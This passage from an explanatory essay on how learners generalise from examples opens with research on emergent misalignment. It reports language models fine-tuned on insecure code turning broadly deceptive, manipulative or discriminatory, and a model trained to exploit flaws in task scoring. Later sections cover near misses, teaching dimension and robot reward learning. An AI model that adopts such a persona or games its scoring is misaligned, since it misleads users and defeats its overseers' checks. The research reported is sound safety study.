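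Betley and colleagues then ran a control experiment in which they kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it as material for a security course. Nadaf reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Elimination can account for this too. An assistant that supplies flawed code on request is being helpful, so "do harm whatever someone asks for" no longer describes the examples. Because "write insecure code" describes both sets equally well, the difference in results suggests that the model fine-tuned on the original set had learned something other than a habit of writing bad code.

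The control has not worked in every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and collected 400 answers from each fine-tuned version. The versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, so the expected order was, if anything, reversed. The first step of training did differ as expected, moving the model slightly further towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational purpose. But a first step on ordinary, harmless conversation moved it further still, so this is weak support for the idea that the model had detected bad intentions.

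Another of Nadaf's results fits the elimination argument better. When he spread the same total amount of bad training data over four subjects instead of one, the model became more broadly misaligned. In the wildcard language, bad advice on both medicine and finance would turn the topic into "?". A network does not follow that rule exactly, since it can generalise from a single topic, but varying the topic had a similar effect.

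### Why the broad reading can win

Both readings fit the insecure code, though the narrow one seems more natural. A learner that always made the most specific guess would have limited the harm to code. Domingues and colleagues write that it is still contested why language models often guess more broadly.

One explanation resembles the Bayesian reasoning about teachers. A language model has learned from text by many kinds of author, so harmful answers are evidence about what kind of character is speaking. The model shifts towards that character, or *persona*, which affects its answers on every subject. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared the internal activity of four models before and after fine-tuning. Patterns connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation were stronger afterwards, and some connected with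 being an assistant were weaker. By artificially strengthening individual patterns, they could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal.

A search of a million web documents for the origin of these patterns found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those stories did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on questions and answers based on the same content did. This may be because the answers, written in the assistant's own voice, are evidence about the assistant rather than about a villain in a story.

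Nadaf tested the persona explanation by intervening during training. He gave a model identical answers, once describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. He then blocked those differences throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking an equally large random part of the activity had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. The experiment shows that this activity is needed for the broad misalignment, but it does not show how to teach the narrow lesson alone.

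Other explanations involve no inference about who is speaking. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that the effect occurs because training on insecure code erodes the internal structures that earlier safety training had built. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave on only one topic, but that learning to misbehave broadly is a more efficient and more stable solution. Similarly, the small network on the bookshelf relied on the background because a small change in *b* reduced the error more than the same change in *a*.

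These explanations overlap, because a persona that already exists in the model could be what makes the broad solution efficient. Domingues and colleagues point out that the supporting experiments used different models, data and training methods, so their results cannot yet distinguish between the explanations.

### The same data in different models

If the demonstrations determined how far a lesson spreads, it would spread equally far in every model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on the same 13 sets of bad examples, using the same procedure. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, with 3,202 test items. For each fine-tuned model, they left out items on the subject of its training.

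They measured each change as a fraction of how much worse the model could still have become. For instance, if the rate of a bad behaviour rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the shift is 40/80, or 0.5. The table gives the average shift for five of the models and the change in their scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Average shift | Change in test scores (percentage points) |
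|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Part of the first model's shift may come from a loss of ability, since a model that gets worse at answering will also make more false statements. That cannot explain the differences among the other models. For 12 of the 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the same questions with good answers, which caused almost no shift. They trained each combination of model and data only once, so some of the variation could be due to chance.

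Training on insecure code had little effect on how these models answered the original eight questions. Their average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00, compared with the 20 per cent that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o. The training was not harmless, though, because the same models showed an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

Models also seem to learn more than one broad reading. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the two differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of bad behaviour. "Do harm whatever someone asks for" is therefore too simple a description of what many of these models learned.

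*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a way to change how widely a lesson spreads without changing the lesson. The researchers trained a model to misbehave while playing a part, such as a competitor or a playful mentor, and measured how far the behaviour was confined to that part. In some runs, they first trained the model to respond in that part as it normally would, using 8,000 ordinary web texts. The later lesson then spread more widely in all nine conditions. For one behaviour, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, narrowness fell from 34.6 points to 2.0 for the competitor and from 18.5 to about zero for the mentor. The examples of bad behaviour were the same with and without the preparation, so ruling out the hypotheses that conflicted with them would have left the same hypotheses in both cases.

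The bad examples had almost no effect on Qwen3.8-27B, but this may have little to do with how the model interpreted them. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned all eight models by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and in 48 of its 64 layers the add-on could not reach the part that combines information from different words. They suggest this may be why the model changed so little.

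## Counterexamples, corrections and changes to the scene

After the robot has gripped a green ball and a red one, two descriptions in the wildcard language still fit, "a ball of any colour" and "any object". No further demonstration can rule out "any object", but the teacher can do so by pointing at a red cube and saying "not this". "Any object" includes red cubes, so the robot discards it and keeps only "a ball of any colour". A green or blue cube would also work.

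A negative example can rule out any over-general hypothesis, because the person can always label one of the unwanted things it accepts. But negative examples alone cannot rule out a hypothesis that is too narrow. If the person would take any ball, "a green ball" is too narrow, but it accepts nothing unwanted, so no negative example can contradict it. The robot needs a positive example, such as a red ball, to learn that colour doesn't matter, and a negative example to learn that type does.

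### One difference or several

Some negative examples are much more useful than others. Suppose the robot has gripped only a green ball, so it still has four hypotheses, and the teacher then says "not this" about a cube.

| Hypothesis | If the cube is green | If the cube is red |
|---|---|---|
| A green ball | Survives | Survives |
| A ball of any colour | Survives | Survives |
| A green object of any type | Removed | Survives |
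| Any object | Removed | Removed |

The green cube differs from the green ball only in type, so the teacher must be rejecting it because of its type. The red cube differs from the ball in both type and colour. The robot learns from the red cube's rejection that at least one of the two matters, but not which.

The negative examples a person is surest about, because they look nothing like what the person wants, are the least informative. A negative example that differs from the demonstrations in *d* of the features that have stayed constant rules out only the wildcard hypotheses that leave all *d* of them free, or 1/2ᵈ of those remaining. When 20 features have stayed constant, 1,048,576 hypotheses remain. A negative example that differs in one of those features removes half of them, one that differs in ten removes 1,024, and one that differs in all 20 removes only "any object". The gap between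 the most and least informative negative examples grows with the number of features.

Distant negative examples can still help when combined with demonstrations. Trinity College's *Version Space Search* gives an example in which objects vary in size, colour and shape. The learner sees two positive examples, a large white ball and a small blue ball, and two negative ones, a small red brick and a large blue cube. The large white ball leaves eight hypotheses. The brick differs from it in all three features and rules out one hypothesis, and the cube, which differs in colour and shape, rules out one more. The small blue ball then rules out five of the remaining six, because it shows that the object need not be large or white. The learner is left with "any ball", since only shape can now explain why the brick and the cube were unwanted.

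### Winston's arches

A *near miss* is a negative example that is very similar to a positive one, ideally with a single difference. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* credits the idea to Patrick Winston, whose doctoral thesis at MIT was *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). In *Lecture 15* (Winston, 2010) of an MIT course, he explains how his program learned what an arch is.

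The program starts with one arch, made of two upright blocks with a third resting on top, and describes it as a network of parts and relations. It does not yet know which relations matter. The teacher then presents further cases one at a time:

1. In a near miss, the uprights no longer support the top block. The program changes "support" to "must support".
2. In another near miss, the uprights touch each other. The program adds "must not touch".
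3. A second arch has a red top instead of a white one. The program now allows red or white.
4. A third arch has a blue top. If the program's world has only those three colours, it concludes that any colour will do.
5. A fourth arch has a wedge on top instead of a brick. The program allows either one, but does not go as far as allowing any toy or any physical object.

Winston points out that near misses always narrow the description and further arches always broaden it. The program also learns something definite at every step, whereas a neural network may learn only a little from each of thousands of examples.

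In the first near miss, two support relations disappear, one for each upright, and the program treats them as a single difference. The label shows only that at least one of the supports matters. Concluding that both matter requires an assumption, which is correct in this case.

The teacher also has to know what the program's description contains. Winston's network leaves out the blocks' height and material, so a teacher can use a taller block without adding a difference. If the network included height, the same case might no longer be a near miss.

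An example from MIT OpenCourseWare applies the method to the problem of the green ball. A teacher shows a program of this kind a series of blue lamps, and the program's model does not require any particular colour. The teacher then presents a red lamp that otherwise matches the model and labels it a near miss. The program can now require blue, which it could not have learned from blue lamps alone.

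### The smallest set of examples

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) worked out how many well-chosen examples a teacher needs for several hypothesis spaces. They require the examples to rule out every hypothesis except the target, so that any learner that chooses a hypothesis consistent with the examples must find it. This also prevents the teacher and learner from cheating with a code, in which showing a particular object stands for a particular hypothesis. The *teaching dimension* of a space is the number of examples needed to teach its hardest target.

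For a target in the wildcard language with *n* features, of which *r* are relevant, the smallest number of examples that identifies the target is *r* + 2. The teacher gives two positive examples that differ in every irrelevant feature and, for each relevant feature, a near miss that differs from the first positive example only in that feature. If every feature is relevant, the smallest number is *n* + 1.

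Suppose Aldo needs sun, warm air and a strong wind to enjoy his water sport. Three of the six features are relevant, so five examples are enough.

| Sky | Air | Humidity | Wind | Water | Forecast | Does Aldo enjoy it? | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Warm | Normal | Strong | Warm | Unchanging | Yes | 64 |
| Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Cool | Changing | Yes | 8 |
| Rainy | Warm | Normal | Strong | Warm | Unchanging | No | 4 |
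| Sunny | Cold | Normal | Strong | Warm | Unchanging | No | 2 |
| Sunny | Warm | Normal | Weak | Warm | Unchanging | No | 1 |

Goldman and Kearns prove their result for features with two values, but the method also works here, where the sky has three.

No smaller set of examples would be enough. With only one positive example, the learner could not rule out that Aldo also needs normal humidity. With fewer than three negative examples, we can, for each one, pick a condition that it breaks and build a hypothesis from those conditions alone. This hypothesis fits all the examples but omits at least one thing that Aldo needs. For instance, if the teacher left out the day with the weak wind, "sunny and warm" would fit all the remaining examples.

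The number of examples needed depends on how many features matter, not on how many the learner perceives. If Aldo's days had 1,000 irrelevant features, five examples would still be enough, but the teacher would have to vary all 1,000 between the two positive examples and hold them all fixed in the near misses.

A learner needs the three near misses to be certain of the right conditions. Goldman and Kearns compare their measure with an earlier one by Natarajan, for learners that always make the most specific guess. Such a learner would name the right conditions after the two enjoyable days, because its built-in preference makes the near misses unnecessary.

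In larger hypothesis spaces, the learner can infer less from each label. If hypotheses can allow any set of values for each feature, the teacher needs three balls and one cube to teach "a ball of any colour". In the unrestricted space, the learner can infer nothing about blue cubes from a label on a red one, so the teacher has to label all six kinds of object.

In another of Goldman and Kearns's cases, negative examples are no help. One hypothesis accepts everything, and each of the others rejects exactly one thing. Suppose a robot can distinguish 100 colours, and its hypotheses are "any colour" and, for each colour, "any colour except that one". A teacher who accepts every colour has nothing to reject, and each demonstration rules out only one rival hypothesis. The robot has to see all 100 colours before it can be sure that colour is irrelevant.

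### Whether people give near misses

People can choose near misses when someone asks them to teach. Goldman and Kearns show that a teacher can use six points to identify a rectangle: two inside it at opposite corners, and four just outside, two beside each of those corners. The students who acted as teachers in Shafto and colleagues' rectangle game chose similar points, but they could see the rectangle, and it had only two dimensions. Someone teaching a robot seldom knows every feature the robot perceives, and may not realise that "any object" is still a possibility.

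People may also find negative examples tedious. In *Learning to Describe Data in Actions*, Maulsby and Witten present Cima, a program that learns how to select and edit data from a user's examples. One of their design requirements was that Cima need as few negative examples as possible because, they say, users see these as "time-wasting errors". They give no measurements of how strongly users feel about this.

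Cima can get negative examples without the user having to invent them. In one scenario, a user wants it to find the local phone numbers in a list of addresses, most of which have the area code 617. The user selects two of these numbers, leaving out the area code, and Cima infers the pattern "three digits, a dash, four digits". It finds the next local number correctly but then proposes one with the area code 403, which the user rejects by choosing "Not this one" from a menu. No general pattern in the seven digits separates the three wanted numbers from the unwanted one, so Cima checks the text before them and finds the 617. The rejection rules out an over-general pattern and also leads Cima to check a feature it had not used.

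This works because Cima guessed too broadly. A robot that always makes the most specific guess will leave the cubes alone from the start, so nobody will have a reason to tell it "not this". A learner gets negative examples as it works only if it sometimes guesses too broadly.

Overreaching is acceptable when the worst result is a cube in the wrong box, but a car should not drive at a pedestrian so that a passenger can label the manoeuvre as unwanted. One alternative is to produce the bad case in a simulation. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, use extended reality, where a person can hold a virtual robot's arm over a virtual laptop to show what the robot should avoid, without risking a real laptop.

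### Pushing the arm

With a real robot, a person can intervene before an attempt goes badly wrong. In what Mehta and Losey call a *correction*, the person pushes, pulls or twists the robot's arm while it acts on its own, to change part of its movement. The robot records both its original path and the person's change. A correction therefore includes an alternative that the person considered worse, which a demonstration does not.

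However, a correction seldom changes only one feature. Ngui and colleagues give the example of someone dragging a robot arm away from a laptop on a table. The same movement also takes the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have wanted any of these effects.

Suppose the push takes the arm 10 cm farther from the laptop and 6 cm farther from the edge, and adds 4 cm to the path. If the robot adjusts the weight of every feature in proportion to the change, it will learn to avoid the laptop, but also to avoid the edge and to prefer long paths. According to Ngui and colleagues, Bajcsy and others showed in 2018 that a robot learns fewer unintended lessons if it updates only the feature that changed most, which here is the distance from the laptop.

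Like Winston's program, this robot assumes the person had one thing in mind. It will still learn the wrong lesson if someone pushes the arm to give the laptop slightly more room and happens to change the arm's posture a great deal. Which feature it picks also depends on how the designers compare centimetres with degrees of rotation. Pushes cannot show whether it matters that a cup is full, because they never change how full it is.

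### Moving the laptop instead

Ngui and colleagues propose correcting the scene. The robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the objects until the movement is acceptable. Since every feature of the motion stays fixed, the reason for the edit must lie in the object that the person moved. Edits can also express wishes that pushing the robot's arm cannot, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop. In extended reality, the person can replace an empty cup with a full one.

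Their method, FERRET, builds on Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL). In FERL, a person teaches the robot a new feature by moving its arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to a clear part of the table. This movement is called a *feature trace*. A neural network then learns a score that falls steadily along each trace, starting at similar values on every trace and ending at similar values. FERRET also accepts traces in which the arm's path stays the same and an object moves.

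Ngui and colleagues compared FERL's network with two new designs. The *relational model* receives a list of facts about each object, including its type, attributes and position relative to the robot's hand. Because the model uses only relative position, moving the laptop left is equivalent to moving the hand right. The *graph model* receives the geometry of the scene and must infer the relations from it. Its two versions scaled distances differently.

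In the simplest test, the models had to learn to avoid a laptop. Every model succeeded with traces of the moving arm, although one version of the graph model needed more traces than the others. When the traces showed the laptop moving instead, only the relational model learned much the same feature as before. FERL's network learned only small areas directly above the laptop, and the graph models marked too large an area as bad.

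### The cup beside the laptop

In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop, and the robot had to avoid the laptop but not the cup. Moving the arm away from one also moved it away from the other, so none of the models learned from these traces that only the laptop mattered. All of them gave high scores to the area where both objects had been. When the traces showed the laptop moving away instead of the arm, the relational model learned roughly the right feature. The graph models again marked too wide an area, and FERL's network did not connect the feature with the laptop at all.

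We can see why by describing each case with two features, whether the arm passes near the laptop and whether it passes near the cup.

| What the person does | Near the laptop? | Near the cup? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the original movement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pushes the arm away | No | No | Yes |
| Moves the laptop away | No | Yes | Yes |

The original movement and the push differ in both features, so the arm may have to avoid the laptop, the cup, or both. The original movement and the edited scene differ only in the laptop, which makes the original a near miss. Those two cases show that the arm must avoid the laptop, but it may also have to stay near the cup. The push rules that out, leaving only "avoid the laptop". Three is the smallest number of cases that Goldman and Kearns's formula allows for one relevant feature out of two. Ngui and colleagues also regard the two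 kinds of correction as complementary, but in this test they compared them separately.

### Showing that something does not matter

In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues again used traces of the moving arm, training the models on equal numbers of traces with an open cup and "no preference" traces with a closed one. The training pushed the models to give every point along a "no preference" trace the same score.

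Such a trace directly conveys that a difference is unimportant, so it is neither a demonstration nor a negative example. For the closed cup, the correct score was zero everywhere, and both versions of the graph model came close to zero. Ngui and colleagues suggest that these models may be better at learning how a feature depends on an object's attributes. FERL's network receives no information about attributes, so it learned the same feature for both cups.

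The evidence for this is still preliminary. Ngui and colleagues made the traces themselves, ran each test with five random seeds, and measured how well the models reproduced a known feature, not how a robot then behaved. They also entered the objects' types and attributes by hand.

An edit that moves one object shows which object matters but not which of its features matters. Moving the laptop may still leave it unclear whether the robot should avoid laptops or anything fragile. To make this clear, the person would have to swap the laptop for another fragile object. Ngui and colleagues plan to study how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. The study could also show whether people move one object at a time, which matters because clearing away the laptop and the cup together would again leave it unclear which object mattered.

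## Asking and telling which features matter

A person is teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The arm passes close to a laptop in some demonstrations and well clear of it in others. The person may not care about the distance to the laptop, or may care but have been too busy with the cup to steer around the laptop every time. A robot with the wildcard language would conclude that the distance does not matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, point out that a robot cannot tell these two cases apart from the demonstrations alone, so they have the robot ask the person.

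### Attention times weight

Merker and colleagues adapt the noisily rational model. Instead of using a single β for all of a person's choices, they give each feature its own β, which measures how consistently the person attends to that feature while demonstrating:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ₁ is the amount of feature 1 along the path, such as the distance from the laptop, and θ₁ is the weight of that feature in the person's reward function.

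The attention β₁ and the weight θ₁ appear only as a product, so two people with the same product behave the same way. Suppose two routes differ only in their distance from the laptop, 10 cm for one and 30 cm for the other. If φ measures distance in units of 10 cm, the person takes the 30 cm route with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2βθ)).

| Person | Attention β | Weight θ | Product | Probability of the wider route |
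|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, cares a little | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Distracted, cares a lot | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Attentive, does not care | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Not attending, cares a lot | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |

If either number is zero, the product is zero, and the demonstrations carry no information about the other number.

Changing the scene does not help when each feature has its own β, because the same product governs the person's choices in every scene, as long as their attention stays the same. When one β applied to everything, swapping a red ball and a green one could distinguish a careless person from one who cared about colour, because we knew how much the person minded walking.

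It helps if the robot gets the person to think about the laptop, because this raises β without changing θ. The person will then start to steer around the laptop if they care about it, and otherwise carry on as before.

### Choosing what to ask

The method of Merker and colleagues has three steps:

1. *Finding neglected features.* The robot calculates how much each feature varies between demonstrations. It compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations, in some of which the demonstrator pursued the feature and in others ignored it. It then picks the set of features that the person most probably neglected.
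2. *Asking.* In the experiment with people, the request took the form "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", followed by a request for more demonstrations that focus on it.
3. *Learning again.* For the features it asked about, the robot assumes a low β in the first demonstrations and a high β in the new ones. For all other features it assumes the reverse. It then looks for a single set of weights that explains both groups of demonstrations.

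The third step separates θ from β. The robot assumes that people attend to what it has just asked about, so it no longer has to infer their attention from their behaviour.

Features the person does not care about also vary a lot, and a robot that asked about all of them would be tiresome. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets to compare. When there are many features, a language model (GPT-5.2) therefore first removes those that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task.

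The test in the first step looks for features that vary a lot, so it will probably miss one that never had a chance to vary. If every ball in the room is green, the gripped balls don't vary in colour, so the person seems to be choosing them carefully by colour. The robot would have no reason to ask whether colour matters. Merker and colleagues list constant features among the causes of ambiguity, but their test would not flag them.

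In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. The simulated teacher neglected one or two of four relevant features in ten demonstrations, and up to five more demonstrations followed. When the teacher had neglected one feature, asking about the features that the test picked out worked better than asking about random ones. When it had neglected two, the advantage was smaller for some pairs than for others. The advantage also remained when four irrelevant objects, such as an apple and a fork, were added; the language model filtered them out. However, the simulated teachers followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret them, so these results do not show whether the formula describes people.

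### Twelve people and a real arm

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. Before each set of demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, performed the movement it currently rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Every participant tried all three versions. The neglected feature was the distance to a person in one task and the distance to the laptop in the other.

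The researchers combined each participant's demonstrations with a fixed initial set, learned a reward function and used it to select paths. They scored these paths by the true reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards among the test paths.

| Before the demonstrations, the robot | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Performed its current best movement | −0.016 |
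| Named the feature | +0.021 |

The score improved only when the robot named the feature, and then by about 2 per cent of the range. The difference from the other two conditions was statistically significant, but it depended on the method's third step, a reweighting that the researchers had applied only in that condition. Without the reweighting, demonstrations given after the robot named a feature lowered the score by 0.017, much as the others did. When the reweighting was applied in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

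So the benefit seems to come mostly from interpreting the demonstrations differently, much less from getting better ones. This fits the formula, in which the robot needs β to work out θ. The question is still useful because a robot that has not named a feature has little reason to assume the person was paying attention to it.

Participants mostly reported emphasising the feature named in the question, and they handled the other features less consistently. After watching the robot's own movement, they often misidentified what it had got wrong. But naming the feature did not significantly reduce their workload, which averaged 25.6 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 28.1 and 28.3 in the other conditions. Five people liked having the feature named best, five preferred to see the robot's movement, and two preferred no guidance. One of those who preferred the movement found it easier to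 make a small change to an existing path than to respond to an abstract description.

The question was itself ambiguous. Some participants took "uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer to the laptop than before. Others kept as far away as they could.

A more serious limitation is that nobody in the study was indifferent to any feature. The researchers told participants that all four features mattered and reminded them before each condition, and the robot always named the neglected feature. The experiment therefore tested whether a robot can recover a feature that people care about but have neglected, but not whether it can recognise one they do not care about, which was the other half of the original problem. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

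### "Does colour matter?"

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of question a robot can ask. A *label query* asks whether a particular case is right, a *demonstration query* asks the person to show something, and a *feature query* asks about a feature directly, such as "Can I pour salt from any height?" When volunteers played the part of a robot learning a task, about 82 per cent of their questions were feature queries, according to Neuroscience News' *Teach Your Robot Well*. In a second experiment, people answered a robot's questions and rated them, and Georgia Tech reports that 72 per cent called the feature queries the smartest.

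A feature query, which asks the teacher whether a feature matters, can settle what demonstrations alone cannot. Suppose the robot has gripped one green ball and treats every non-empty set of the six kinds of object as a hypothesis. The 32 sets that include the green ball are left. The robot asks whether colour matters, and the teacher says no. This leaves only "a ball of any colour" and "any object", since the other sets don't treat all colours alike. The robot then asks whether type matters, the teacher says yes, and only "a ball of any colour" remains. Two answers would still be enough with 100 colours instead of three.

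The same two questions reveal much less about the teacher who wants only green balls. This teacher answers yes to both, which leaves 27 of the 32 hypotheses, because the robot learns that colour matters but not which colours are acceptable. In the wildcard language, the same two answers would leave only "a green ball". This teacher has to say "green balls and nothing else" to be understood by a robot with unrestricted hypotheses.

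Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, used feature queries to teach a robot nine spatial concepts, such as "near" and "upright". The robot asked three questions, including "Does the size of the objects matter?", and dropped the inputs that the answers made unnecessary. This made learning considerably faster for all nine concepts. The answers were simulated and always correct. To test the effect of human error, Bobu and colleagues flipped some of the labels on individual examples, and learning tolerated error rates of up to about 10 per cent. A wrong answer to a feature query would probably do more damage than a wrong label, because the robot would drop the input and no later example could bring it back.

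### Penalising attention to the wrong things

People often say what matters without being asked, as in "Stay away from the laptop". *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses such instructions to train a neural network that scores the states a robot arm passes through. Each state is a list of 19 numbers giving the position and orientation of the gripper and the positions of the person, laptop and table. A language model reads the instruction and produces a *mask*, which marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0).

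Training then adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the network's score:

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here r is the learned reward, s is a state in the demonstration, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with noise added to number *j*, and mⱼ is the mask. The factor 1 − mⱼ is zero for relevant numbers, so they add nothing to the penalty. Training minimises L_IRL + λ × L_mask, where L_IRL measures how poorly the reward function explains the demonstrations and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

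In the bookshelf example, where the output was *a* × stack + *b* × background, any *a* and *b* that added up to 1 fitted the demonstrations as long as the two inputs matched. More demonstrations of the same kind would not have narrowed down the choice. If someone marks the background as irrelevant, and the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Masked IRL, the average penalty is λ|*b*|/2. Of the solutions that fit, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 has the smallest penalty, so the mask leads the robot to go by the stacked book.

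In simulation, a network that received the instruction only as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match one trained with the penalty, measured by how often the learned reward function scored the better of two paths higher. The researchers generated the instructions from the simulated person's true preferences, so an instruction could be vague but never wrong.

Hwang and colleagues also measured the masks' accuracy. In the table, *precision* is the share of the numbers marked relevant that were actually relevant, *recall* is the share of the relevant numbers that the mask marked, and F1 combines the two.

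| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear, such as "Stay away from the laptop" | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

To clarify an instruction, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person says "Stay away" and the arm makes a detour around the table, the model can infer "Stay away from the table". The instruction and the demonstration thus clarify each other. In a test with six simple preferences, the model produced the right instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. For training, Hwang and colleagues used the most accurate of five rounds, so a typical round might give slightly worse results.

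If a mask includes an irrelevant number, the network remains as free to rely on that number as it was before. Leaving out a relevant number is worse, because training then pushes the network to ignore something the person cares about. Clarifying the instructions led to masks with fewer irrelevant numbers, but it did not reduce the omission of relevant ones. Recall fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. With clear instructions, the masks left out nothing relevant.

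The method also worked on a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. The gap between the paths it chose and the best available path was 45 per cent smaller than for the network that had the instruction only as an input. With perfect masks in place of the language model's, the gap was 59 per cent smaller than that network's.

### Pointing at what matters

In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter before demonstrating a task, then names important objects aloud during the demonstration. A vision model finds these objects in the camera images, and the program blacks out everything else. One network learns to copy the teacher's actions from the masked images and must also encode where the markers are. Another learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot can later work without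 markers or instructions.

Dai and colleagues address another tie between features. If a cup always stands beside a bowl in the demonstrations, the robot can learn to reach for a spot beside the bowl instead of for the cup. They show that, as with the bookshelf, a linear model's weights can shift from the cup to the bowl without changing any action in training. In four tasks with such coincidences on a real robot arm, their method succeeded more often than two alternatives, one that also used language and one that also received images of the relevant objects.

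Markers and words take time that the teacher could spend on more demonstrations. To test whether they are worth that time, Dai and colleagues gave ten people five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with markers and words and once without. People gave about nine demonstrations with them and eleven without. The researchers then pooled the participants' data and trained each version on about seven minutes' worth.

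The robot succeeded in over 77 per cent of trials with the extra information and in about 40 per cent without it. Each figure comes from 27 trials, covering nine test scenes and three training runs. Pooling the teachers' data hides how much they differ. Eight of the ten teachers had interacted with robots before.

Failures to pick up the cup support the view that irrelevant objects had confused the robot trained without markers and words. It failed to pick up the cup in 48 per cent of trials, compared with 15 per cent for the robot trained with them, even though the cup always started in the same place. At that stage of the task, the scenes differed mainly in how the other objects were arranged.

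A marker picks out an object, not one of its features. If the teacher put a marker on the green ball, the masked images would show a green ball on a black background, and the robot would still not know whether a red ball would also be acceptable. The teacher would need to say that colour does not matter, or put markers on balls of several colours.

### When the information is wrong

Dai and colleagues assume that the teacher identifies everything that matters. In one of their simulated tasks, the robot has to open a drawer if a light bulb is on and move a sliding door if it is off. Naming the bulb helped the robot learn this from 40 demonstrations. If a teacher forgot to mention the bulb, the program would black it out, and the robot could not tell from the masked images which action to take. More demonstrations would not help, because the program would black out the bulb in those too.

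A penalty is more forgiving than deletion. Suppose someone wrongly marks the stacked book as irrelevant in the bookshelf task. If the book and the background always match, even a small penalty leads to *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the robot relies entirely on the background, which is worse than having no mask. But the real data for this task also included 20 demonstrations, out of 120, in which there was a stacked book in front of a white background. We can work out the best *a* and *b* for these data if training minimises the average squared error plus the penalty:

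| Treatment of the stacked book | *a* | *b* | Output for a stacked book, white background |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 1 | 0 | +1 (vertical, correct) |
| Wrong mask, penalty with λ = 0.1 | 0.955 | 0.03 | +0.925 (vertical, correct) |
| Wrong mask, input deleted | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 (horizontal, wrong) |

With the weak penalty, the 20 demonstrations almost completely override the mistake. A penalty about 13 times as strong would override the demonstrations instead.

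Experiments by Hwang and colleagues show the same pattern. When they deleted the numbers the language model had marked as irrelevant, the robot did poorly, and it got worse relative to the other methods as the number of demonstrations increased. With the penalty, the robot continued to do better than it did with the network without a mask. So it is safer to let demonstrations outweigh a statement about relevance than to treat the statement as a fixed rule, but this only works if the demonstrations contain cases that contradict the statement.

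A language model can also be wrong about what a particular person wants. Merker and colleagues' filter prompts the model to judge what matters to a typical person and to reject any feature whose importance is unclear. Most people carrying coffee do not mind moving it past an apple. If someone did mind, perhaps because they wanted to keep coffee off the fruit, the filter would remove the apple before the robot considered asking about it. The robot would therefore be least likely to ask about unusual wishes, which are also the ones it is least likely to guess.

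### Features that are not on the list

These methods mostly select features from a list prepared in advance. Merker and colleagues assume the robot has a set of candidate features, and Hwang and colleagues can mask only the numbers in the state. In a study with ten people, Dai and colleagues matched what each teacher said to a prepared list of the objects in the room.

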